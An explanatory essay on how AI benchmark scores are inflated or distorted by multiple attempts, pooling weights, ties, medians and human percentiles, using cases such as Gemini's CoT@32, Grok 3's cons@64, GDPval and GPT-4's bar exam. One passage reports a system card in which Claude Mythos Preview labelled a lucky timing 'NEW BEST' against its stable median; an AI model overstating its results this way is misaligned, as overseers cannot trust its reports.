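Majority voting avoids this problem because it needs no answer key, but it needs answers short enough to compare and takes about *k* times as much computation as one attempt. A company can build the extra computation into a product and test that product. In July 2025, Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported scores of 38.6% for xAI's Grok 4 with tools and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, which uses multiple agents. The higher score fairly describes Heavy but would be misleading as a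 score for the ordinary version.

Some tasks allow no second attempt. If an AI agent emails the wrong client or deletes the wrong files, a later success doesn't undo the damage. For such tasks, pass@1 is the right figure for one use and pass^k for repeated use. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten tasks without a failure.

### Comparisons with unequal attempts

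Differences in the number of attempts matter most when a company compares its model with a rival's. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported an MMLU score of 90.04%, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* explained that the two scores came from different methods. GPT-4's prompt contained five solved examples ("5-shot"), while Gemini's method combined step-by-step reasoning with 32 attempts ("CoT@32").

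CoT@32 is a variation on majority voting. According to Google's technical report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 1.0*, the model reasons step by step to an answer several times, and the most common answer counts if agreement exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the model gives a single answer without step-by-step reasoning. Google chose the threshold on a separate set of questions, which avoids a selection effect.

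Gemini still led by 90.04% to 87.29% when both models used CoT@32, but GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both used the 5-shot method. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied to the criticism by pointing out that the technical report included the matched comparison. That is a good defence of the report, but it doesn't help people who saw only the announcement. A later version of Google's page for the model has a note saying that the evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques.

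The same page describes Gemini as the first model to beat human experts (89.8%) on MMLU. This claim also depends on CoT@32, since Gemini's 5-shot score is six points below the experts'. Users had no button for the method at the time, and thezvi wondered when products would include it. These scores also don't show how much of Gemini's gain came from the 32 attempts and how much from the step-by-step reasoning, because the method changed both.

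In February 2025, a similar dispute arose over Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, and labelled the score cons@64, meaning a majority vote among 64 attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* also gave single-attempt scores of 77.3% for Grok 3 and 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting. Grok 3's lead of almost seven points therefore depended on comparing its 64 attempts with o3-mini's one.

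An OpenAI employee objected to the comparison. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI had copied OpenAI's own practice. If so, the complaint was somewhat hypocritical, but the comparison was still uneven. Readers can't correct for this by assuming that voting adds the same amount to every model. With one attempt, the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82% and the full Grok 3 scored 77.3%, but with voting Grok 3 mini scored 90.8% and Grok 3 scored 93.3%. Finding out whether Grok 3 was better than o3-mini with 64 attempts would have required testing o3-mini with 64 attempts too.

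Anthropic's claim about its engineering hiring test is harder to judge because it compares the model with people. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, states that the model "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within the test's two-hour limit. A footnote adds that the result used parallel test-time compute, which the company describes as combining several "tries" and selecting among them. VentureBeat's news report, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here*, put this condition in the same sentence as the claim. For most of the other evaluations in the announcement, Anthropic averaged five independent trials.

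Tristan Hume, who designed the test, later published the scores in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Candidates optimise a program for a simulated computer chip and are scored on how many clock cycles it needs, with fewer being better. Hume reports that Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles in a casual session, roughly equal to the best human result in two hours. With two hours in Anthropic's system for parallel attempts, it reached 1,579. The claim that it beat every candidate therefore depends on the parallel attempts.

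Selecting among attempts is legitimate here, because the simulator scores each program automatically and anyone can keep the fastest. The human record was also the best result from a large pool, since more than 1,000 people have taken some version of the test. But a two-hour limit restricts a person's total effort, but not that of a system that can make many attempts at once, and Anthropic didn't give the cost of the extra computing. The comparison is also complicated because both the record-holder and Opus 4.5 had help. The record-holder had made heavy use of an earlier Claude model. In a session that Hume watched, apparently the one that reached 1,790 cycles, Opus 4.5 stopped early and found the crucial trick only after he told it what cycle count was possible.

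The footnote also states that, without a time limit, the model matched the best-ever human candidate. Hume writes that the fastest human solution is still substantially better than anything Claude has achieved. Both statements can be true only if the footnote compares the model without a time limit to people who had one, which few readers would have guessed.

### Sixty-eight open problems and two budgets

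Mathematics has an unusually good automatic checker in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs and have software verify every step. This makes repeated attempts useful, but a verified proof doesn't show how many attempts failed before it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI's results on open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call such announcements a numerator without a denominator.

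To measure a success rate, the evaluation used a fixed list of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 (3%), at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models settled none.

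The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, the model settled five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the benchmark run solved 2 of 68 problems and that extra attempts brought the total to 5. A headline of "5 of 68" would be true, but the announcement states twice that the extra attempts are not a benchmark score. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost roughly $67,000 each.

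Most of that money went on failed attempts. The researchers tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures between two and five times each, 172 attempts in all, and none succeeded. Astra settled two conjectures on every attempt and three on only some, so extra attempts made a difference only for those three. The formulas for pass@k don't strictly apply to these figures, because the budgets and set-ups changed between attempts.

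The official score could also have been 3 of 68. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software metered its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Astra disproved conjecture 1 during the benchmark run, but when Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs, that solution came to $405. They left it out of the score because it exceeded the $300 limit. They also mention that one flaw remains, because Astra saw the wrong spending figures while it worked and might have paced itself differently with the right ones.

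By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), separately labels solutions from official runs, Epoch's other attempts and outsiders. Only solutions from official runs count towards a model's score. Epoch allows a different number of attempts on another set of open problems, where each model gets four attempts at each problem (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026), so a count of solved problems there isn't comparable with Astra's 2 of 68.

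### Successes that a model can't repeat

Averaging over several attempts gives a fair estimate of pass@1, but it can hide whether the model succeeds reliably on a few items or occasionally on many. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) examined this directly by having each model attempt 99 questions five times each. The questions were about real biological data, such as which organ a set of cells came from. Up to five experts had also tried each question; 76 were solved by at least one expert and the other 23 by none.

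Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the first group and 23.5% on the second. Among the questions in the first group that it solved at all, it solved 86% at least four times out of five and 9% only once or twice. In the second group, both shares were 44%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, the share solved at least four times out of five fell more sharply, from 75% to 22%. Mythos Preview wrote this analysis, which is partly about itself, and Anthropic's staff said it was sound.

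The harder group has only 23 questions, and its percentages imply that Opus 4.6 solved 9 of them at least once: 4 at least four times, 1 three times and 4 only once or twice. From the same 115 attempts, Anthropic could therefore have reported that the model solved 39% of the questions at least once, succeeded in 23.5% of its attempts, or solved 17% of the questions at least four times. Anthropic used the 23.5% figure, which is the right one for a user who will ask once.

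Mythos Preview interpreted success in all five attempts at a question as a sign of a reliable method, and success in only one as probably luck. Five attempts are too few to establish this for any single question, because one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 62%, and five successes with a rate as low as 57%. The contrast between the two groups is better evidence, because it appears in every model Anthropic examined.

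The way Anthropic divided the questions also affects the comparison with people. It counted a question as solvable if any of up to five experts got it right, which is close to a pass@5 for humans. By definition, the expert panel scores 100% on the solvable questions and 0% on the rest. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* gives Mythos Preview's averages on the two groups as 82.6% and 29.6%. Anthropic is right that the model solved questions the panel couldn't, but because the panel scores 0% on the second group, a model needs only one correct answer to beat it there.

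## Pooling results across tasks, groups and studies

Pooling means combining results from different tasks, groups, models or studies into one figure. Every pooled figure depends on a set of weights, so two people can pool the same results honestly and get very different numbers. On Anthropic's biology questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% on the 76 solvable ones and 23.5% on the other 23. The pooled score would have been 65% if every question counted equally, or 50% if the two groups counted equally.

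### The weights in an average

If a model takes K tasks and scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, its pooled score is

*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*_K*s*_K, where the weights add up to 1

A micro-average weights every item equally, so a task with *n* of the N items has a weight of *n*/N, while a macro-average gives each of the K tasks a weight of 1/K.

If a model scores 90% on 1,000 grammar items and 50% on 100 law items, it gets 950 of the 1,100 items right, a micro-average of 86.4%. Its macro-average, the mean of the two scores, is 70%. The micro-average suits a reader whose work has about ten grammar questions for every legal one, and the macro-average suits a reader who cares equally about both subjects. For someone who only needs legal answers, the relevant figure is the 50% on law items.

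The macro-average is also less precise, because half of its weight comes from only 100 items. Its 95% margin of error is about 5 points, compared with about 2 for the micro-average. Real benchmarks differ in size just as much. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives every benchmark equal weight, one GSM8K problem counts as much as 10.6 MMLU questions.

Micro-averages tend to flatter a system that does worst on rare categories. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, cite a system for classifying toxic text with a micro-average of 88.76% and a macro-average of 67.98%. (Both are F1 scores, which fall with missed cases and with false alarms.)

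An evaluator can also skip averaging and rank models by their weakest score. Gilda and Gilda tried this on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard from Stanford with 54 models and ten tests. The top five models by average and the top five by weakest score had no model in common. However, the weakest scores were often on translation, which HELM Lite measures with BLEU, a metric of how much the wording overlaps with a reference translation. Good translations can score low on BLEU, so the second ranking may largely reflect how the models scored on translation. Gilda and Gilda recommend using the weakest score where one failure spoils everything else, as false facts spoil a fluent answer. Otherwise, they mainly want evaluators to say which method they chose.

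### A better system with a lower total

Different weights can even reverse a comparison. In this invented example, two systems each take 100 items:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59% |
| System B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80% |

System A scores higher than system B on both easy and hard items, yet its total is 21 points lower. This is Simpson's paradox, which Edward Simpson described in 1951. It arises here because A was tested mostly on hard items and B mostly on easy ones. With A's mix of items, B would score 50%, which is 9 points below A. B's easier mix raises its score by 30 points.

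If system A does better than system B on every kind of item, pooling can't reverse that ranking in an ordinary benchmark run, where both systems take the same items and the evaluator scores all of them. Each kind of item then has the same weight in both averages, so A's average is higher whatever the weights are.

Pooled success rates can mislead when the models being compared faced different mixes of easy and hard tasks. For example, a company might compare two models on the requests users sent to each, when users gave their hardest problems to the model they trusted more. The stronger model could then have the lower success rate.

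Dropping unfinished items has the same effect. Suppose A and B both start 100 easy and 100 hard items. A finishes all of them, gets 95 easy and 50 hard ones right, and scores 72.5%. B gets 90 easy items right but runs out of time on 75 of the hard ones, and gets 10 of the other 25 right. If the evaluator drops the 75 unfinished items, B scores 100 out of 125, or 80%, and wins. If they count as failures, B scores 50%. (Deciding which items to exclude raises other problems too.)

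Reporting results for easy and hard items separately shows the reversal. An evaluator who still wants one number can apply the same weights to both systems. With equal weights for easy and hard items, A scores 72.5% and B scores 65%.

### What a higher average establishes

Even with identical items and weights, a model can have the best average without being better at most tasks. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examines what researchers may claim based on an average. Calling a model "state of the art" suggests that its lead is sizeable, that it wins on most tasks and that it would keep its rank if the benchmark changed slightly. Oh tests each of these implications with an established statistical measure.

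Two hypothetical models each have a small average lead over the same rival on ten tasks. Model X beats the rival by 20 points on one task and trails by 1 point on each of the other nine, so its average lead is 1.1 points. Model Y leads by 0.5 points on each of five tasks and by 1.5 points on each of the other five, so its average lead is 1 point.

| Test | Calculation | Must exceed | Model X | Model Y |
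|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | average lead ÷ standard deviation of the leads across tasks | 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.9 |
| Win rate | share of tasks won | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Breakdown point | smallest share of tasks whose removal ends the lead | 20% | 10% | no removal ends it |

Model X has the larger average lead and fails all three tests, while Model Y passes them all.

Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models (or among 14 on the two time-series leaderboards).

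| Leaderboard | Subject | Pairs failing at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | language models | 39% |
| Open VLM | models that interpret images | 42% |
| LiveBench | language models | 44% |
| Open ASR | speech recognition | 46% |
| VBench | video generation | 54% |
| TabArena, regression | data in tables | 58% |
| TabArena, multiclass | data in tables | 59% |
| TabArena, binary | data in tables | 61% |
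| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | time series | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | time series | 75% |

Oh's headline finding, that more than half of the comparisons fail at least one test, is also a pooled figure. Counting every pair equally gives 52%, and counting every leaderboard equally gives 54%. But TabArena appears three times and TSFM-Bench twice, and counting each project once gives 50.4%. All three figures are only slightly above half, and the finding describes language models poorly, because fewer than half of the pairs fail on each of their two leaderboards.

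Someone might object that the thresholds are too strict, especially as failing any one of three tests is enough. Oh replies that they are lenient. Other researchers have recommended a win rate of at least 75% before claiming superiority, and 0.2 is the conventional threshold for a small effect. Lowering the required win rate to 50% still leaves between 35% and 75% of pairs failing, depending on the leaderboard. (Elsewhere Oh claims that the rate stays above 50% on all ten under the most lenient settings, which contradicts these figures.)

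Oh's data also suggest that combining three tests inflates the failure rate only a little. On HELM MMLU, the tests' individual failure rates are 23%, 34% and 35%. If the failures were independent, 67% of pairs would fail at least one test, but only 39% do, so the tests mostly fail the same pairs. This overlap weakens the objection that Oh's method is too strict, but it also weakens the claim that the tests detect distinct problems.

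A more serious problem affects the TabArena regression result. In regression, a model predicts a number, and Oh averaged the raw errors across 13 data sets. Those errors are in the units of whatever is being predicted, so an error of $10,000 on a house price would far outweigh an error of 3 degrees on a temperature. If a single data set out of *k* accounts for the whole gap between two models, the effect size is 1/√*k*, which is 0.28 for 13 data sets. Oh's average effect size on this leaderboard was also 0.28, and it hardly varied between pairs of models, so one data set probably determined most of the comparisons. TabArena's own leaderboard rates models by wins instead of averaging raw errors, so some of the fragility probably comes from how Oh pooled the results.

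These tests don't replace tests of statistical significance. On Open ASR, which has only eight data sets, 54% of pairs pass all three of Oh's tests, but only 9% differ significantly. On HELM MMLU, 75% of pairs differ significantly and 39% fail at least one of Oh's tests, so at least 14% differ significantly but fail a test. In those pairs, the difference is probably real but too small or too uneven to support a broad claim.

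Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem either. On HELM MMLU, 30% of model pairs fail the test with a sample of 7 subjects, and 39% fail with all 57. Failures are most common at the top of the ranking, with 53% of pairs failing among the best ten models and 20% among the best sixty. Oh doesn't think a failed test disqualifies a model, and suggests only that researchers write "ranks first on this benchmark" and give the win rate.

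### Wins, ties and losses

Pooling outcomes, such as wins and ties, can blur a comparison as much as pooling tasks. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, such as spreadsheets, reports and presentations. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) reported in *GDPval* that the best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time on 220 tasks from 44 occupations.

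This measure counts ties as wins, so if two equally good professionals tie in 20% of comparisons, each wins 40%, loses 40% and scores 60%. Readers could easily mistake a score of 50% for a sign that model and professional are equally good. A fairer measure of parity is the share of wins plus half the share of ties, which is 50% for two equal competitors however often they tie.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons and states that it "outperforms industry professionals" at these tasks. It lost the other 29.1%, so it won more often than it lost only if ties made up less than 41.8% of comparisons. Ties were probably rarer than that, which would make the claim true, but the combined figure doesn't establish it.

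The same pooling makes models harder to compare. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives these combined figures for models available in 2026:

| Model | Wins or ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-5.5 lost less often than Claude Opus 4.7, but it may not have won more often. The table would look the same if GPT-5.5 had won 50% and tied 34.9%, while Opus 4.7 had won 60% and tied 20.3%. With half credit for ties, Opus 4.7 would then lead 70% to 67%.

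For some purposes, a tie really is as good as a win. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if a professional tries the model once, reviews its work, and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough:

time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × professional's time

A professional takes 404 minutes on average and a review takes 109. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and its *w* is 39.0%, so the expected time is 360 minutes, or 1.12 times faster than working alone. If *w* were 30%, the process would be only 1.02 times faster. The paper defines *w* as how often experts rate the model's work better, but OpenAI later reported a nearly identical 38.8% for GPT-5 under the label "wins or ties", so the 39.0% probably includes ties. Including ties makes sense here, because a firm can use work that is as good as its own employee's, but the definition should have mentioned them.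 *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, also credits a tie with the full dollar value of the task.

Losses also vary in severity. When other experts re-examined the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. A firm deciding whether to use the model unsupervised would care far more about that 3% than about the total number of losses.

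GDPval also shows that weighting can matter even when every group has the same number of items. The 220 tasks include five from each occupation, so the micro-average and the macro-average across occupations are the same. Both count a task worth $13 as much as one worth $4,114. Models did worse on longer tasks, which are usually worth more, so weighting tasks by value would probably lower their scores.

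### One trial, two answers

A trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory biology shows what pooling can add and how it can mislead. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with language models as well. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks modelled on the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The primary endpoint, the main outcome fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

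| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | Planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Yes |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) | Yes |
| Core tasks, pooled model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | No |
| A typical task, pooled model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | No |

The primary endpoint alone is weak evidence that language models were useless to beginners or got in their way, because it rests on only nine people who finished. If one more participant with a language model had finished, the success rates would have been 6.5% with a language model and 6.6% without. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

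The pooled estimate uses much more of the data, because it also counts people who completed one or two tasks. The researchers used partial pooling, which is a compromise between treating the tasks as unrelated and assuming that language models help equally with all of them. In its simplest form, the estimate for each task is

(τ² × *y* + σ² × μ) / (τ² + σ²)

where *y* is the effect seen on that task, σ is its standard error, μ is the average effect and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks. A task with precise results mostly keeps its own estimate, while one with few successes moves towards the average. The actual model was more elaborate, as it worked with successes and failures and allowed for differences in participants' skill.

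In the pooled model, AI made beginners an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but the interval runs from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase, and the estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%. A headline giving only the pooled estimate would have left out this uncertainty. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial. To guard against picking a convenient answer, they selected among four models by how well each predicted held-out data, and the other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

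Hong and colleagues put both results in their abstract. The OpenAI biology study that Chan criticised reported only the conclusion from separate tests, which pooling the parts would have changed. Together, Hong's results suggest that mid-2025 language models gave beginners a modest benefit at most, and that the trial was too small to rule out either no benefit or a doubling. They are weak evidence about later models.

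Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps across the tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 22 results are far from independent. Nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward.

The trial could also have produced a misleading comparison like the one between systems A and B, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. If language models helped weaker participants past the first task, the people who reached the second task with a model would have been weaker on average than those who reached it without one. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by counting everyone assigned to each group, including people who dropped out, instead of only those who reached the second task. When they counted only the 128 people with good attendance, the difference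 in growing cells became statistically significant (80% against 62.5%, P = 0.025).

### When pooling is right

Researchers who pool separate trials usually weight each result by its precision, giving it a weight proportional to 1/(standard error)². Suppose three companies test the same coding assistant and measure how much more work their programmers complete:

| | Gain | Standard error | Weight by precision |
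|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 10% | 5 points | 88% |
| Company 2 | 30% | 15 points | 10% |
| Company 3 | 60% | 30 points | 2% |

The simple average gain is 33%, but weighting by precision gives 13%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 22%. The weighted average assumes the assistant has the same true effect everywhere. A random-effects analysis instead allows the effect to differ between companies, and adds an estimate of that variation to each trial's squared standard error. This makes the weights more even and raises the pooled gain to 22%, with an interval from just below zero to 45%.

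All three are standard calculations on the same data, and a vendor who ran them all could advertise 33%, or claim statistical significance for 13%. Pooling is much more trustworthy if the researchers choose the method before seeing the results, and it makes most sense when the effects are similar. The differences between the gains in the table could be due to chance (P = 0.13), though with only three trials this test would detect only large differences.

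If the effects clearly differ, the pooled figure may not match any of them. Suppose one company gains 20% and another loses 10%, each with a standard error of 5 points. The pooled result is a 5% gain, which neither company saw and a third company has little reason to expect. The third company's managers would learn more from finding out why the first two differed. They can only start to do that if the researchers publish each company's result beside the average.

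## Medians, quartiles and human percentiles

A single extreme result can distort an average, so evaluators often report a median or a trimmed mean instead. Others rank a model against a group of people, placing it in "the top 10%", for example. A median leaves out most of the results by design, and a percentile depends on who is in the group.

### Four failures and a median above human level

Researchers who test a system on many tasks often put the scores on a common scale:

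relative score = (system's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A system that does no better than random play gets 0, and one that matches an average person gets 1. Suppose a system takes nine tasks and its relative scores are

0, 0, 0, 0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 10

The median is 1.1, so the developer could truthfully report a median score above human level, although the system fails four of the nine tasks outright. The mean is about 1.7, but without the last task it would be 0.64. The interquartile mean is 0.72. (A quarter of nine isn't a whole number, so this drops two tasks from each end.)

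| | Median | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.1 | 1.68 | 0.72 |
| The four failures rise to human level | 1.1 | 2.12 | 1.12 |
| The task at 1.1 fails too | 0 | 1.56 | 0.50 |
| The best task falls from 10 to 2 | 1.1 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Fixing all four failures would greatly improve the system but leave the median at 1.1, while one more failure would lower it to 0. This is because the median depends only on the order of the results and the value of the middle one. A developer could avoid the problem by reporting that the system beats an average person on five tasks and fails four.

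### How many runs were "top-performing"?

The eight runs in the first section had a median of 58 and a top-quartile mean of 73.5, a gap of 15.5 points. A developer could describe the higher figure as the average of its "top-performing runs", but the same phrase could describe an average of more than two runs. The best run scored 77, the best two averaged 73.5, the best three 69.7 and the best four 67. The phrase means little unless the developer states how many runs it averaged and how many it did in total.

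A score reported as "up to 77%" also needs the number of runs, because the expected best result keeps rising with more runs. If results follow a bell curve, the top-quartile mean instead settles at about 1.27 standard deviations above the overall mean as the number of runs grows. This makes it fairer for comparing developers that ran different numbers of tests, as long as readers don't mistake it for typical performance.

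Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives an example of the model reporting a lucky result. While speeding up a program, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them on identical code. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST". By Anthropic's estimate, that time was about two standard deviations below the median. Even 80 repeats of the same code would have an 84% chance of producing at least one time that fast by luck. Anthropic lists the episode among the model's shortcomings compared with Anthropic's researchers.

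The card's results on AI research tasks also mix summary statistics. One row gives the best speed-up on a task (399 times) and another gives an average speed-up (52 times). The labels make this clear, but anyone who copies the numbers without them will be comparing a maximum with a mean.

### A hundred runs instead of five

Reinforcement learning researchers used to compare algorithms largely by their median score across a set of video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), the main study of how medians mislead AI researchers, examined how much those medians depended on luck. Researchers usually reported only three to ten runs per game because training takes so much computing. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor.

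The study used Atari 100k, a benchmark that needs less computing, in which an algorithm has two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 games. Agarwal's group trained five published algorithms 100 times each. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and calculated the median using the method typical of papers, which is to average the runs for each game and take the middle of the 26 averages.

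These medians varied so much that the published order of two algorithms, DER and OTR, may be wrong. The study estimated that closer to 50 to 100 runs were needed, rather than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. In another test, the group compared an algorithm called SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement with the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. When they didn't raise the scores, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

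The medians were also biased, meaning that the average result of many small experiments would still be wrong. Suppose task A always scores 0.4, task B always scores 0.6, and task C scores 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. C averages 0.5, so the true median of the three averages is 0.5. With one run per task, the median is 0.6 when C scores 2 and 0.4 when C scores 0, so the expected median is 0.45. If C instead scored 0.67 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, its average would still be about 0.5, but the expected median would be 0.55.

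The direction of the bias therefore depends on how an algorithm's scores vary, so the medians of two algorithms can be biased in opposite directions. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a rival algorithm.

Several published claims looked much weaker after the re-analysis:

- CURL had a higher published median than DER, but its developers had used a method that relied on maximum scores. Scored the same way, DER did far better than CURL.
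- On six simulated robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to have improved on.
- On Procgen, a set of 16 games, one claimed improvement had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game. Several others had a 50% to 70% chance.

The Procgen figures are the easiest to overinterpret because they don't reflect the size of each difference. An algorithm that wins on 60% of games could still have a large and genuine average lead.

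A single game could also distort the mean. On the full Atari benchmark of 55 games, two algorithms scored more than 50 times human level on James Bond. That one game added more than 0.9 to each algorithm's mean, nearly as much as human-level scores on all 55 games would have added.

### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, calculated over all runs on all games. With ten runs on each of 26 games, that is the average of the middle 130 of the 260 scores. If results follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more data than the mean for the same precision, while the interquartile mean needs about 20% more. In the Atari data, the interquartile mean was much less uncertain and considerably less biased than the median, and it could show a given improvement with far fewer runs.

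The interquartile mean leaves out half the results, including the worst failures and the greatest successes. Suppose one system scores 1.2 on all eight tasks in a test, and another scores 1.2 on six of them and 0 on two. Both have an interquartile mean of 1.2, but anyone relying on the second system would want to know about the two failures.

The researchers answer in part that the median is worse, because a system can fail nearly half its tasks without affecting its median, whereas its interquartile mean will drop sharply. This is true, as the nine-task example shows, but it doesn't help when the failures are all in the bottom quarter.

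Their better answer is to report other measures too. One is the optimality gap, which is how far a system falls short of a target on average. If the target is human level, it is

gap = average of max(0, 1 − relative score)

The two eight-task systems have gaps of 0 and 0.25, and the nine-task system has a gap of 0.44. The gap has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect how far scores exceed the target. To show the full range of scores, the study recommends performance profiles, curves showing the share of runs above each score.

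The objection matters in practice because the measures gave conflicting results on the full Atari benchmark. Newer algorithms typically improved on the median and the interquartile mean, but seemed to do worse on games where they were still below human level. A paper that reported only the interquartile mean would not have shown this.

Agarwal's group say the best choice of summary is an open question, and they warn that more sophisticated statistics can also be abused in new ways. Even papers that follow their advice need to define their terms. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) adopts the interquartile mean, the optimality gap and performance profiles, but describes the gap as the proportion of scores below the target. With a target of 1, a system that scores 0.9 on every task has a gap of 0.1 by the original definition and 1 by this one. The difference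 may just be loose wording, but a reader comparing two papers couldn't be sure.

The interquartile mean is a good default for comparing training methods, where researchers mainly want a stable measure of general progress, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether a system is reliable enough to use.

### GPT-4 and the top 10%

Quartiles and percentiles are also used to compare a model with a group of people. The best-known example is from March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the American licensing exam for lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test takers.

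OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a possible basis in a footnote to an early draft of a paper by the researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam. The footnote compared GPT-4's score with a chart from a recent sitting. That score, 298 out of 400, is close to the 90th percentile on the chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

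Martínez compared the same score with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from Illinois charts, while the last two are Martínez's own estimates. He assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, based on official data, and worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass rate. On this curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. The share of successful candidates who score below GPT-4 is therefore

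(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%

The paper's abstract gives this figure as the 48th percentile, which is what the same calculation produces for a rounded score of 300.

The same improvement in score can also produce a larger or smaller rise in percentile, depending on how many people have similar scores. Going from 280 to 300 moves a candidate from the 73rd to the 90th percentile among February candidates, but from the 15th to the 48th among those who passed.

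Martínez also questioned the score itself. He reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, but the people who graded GPT-4's essays did not report using an official marking guide or the exam's training for graders. This makes the essay percentiles the least certain figures in the table.

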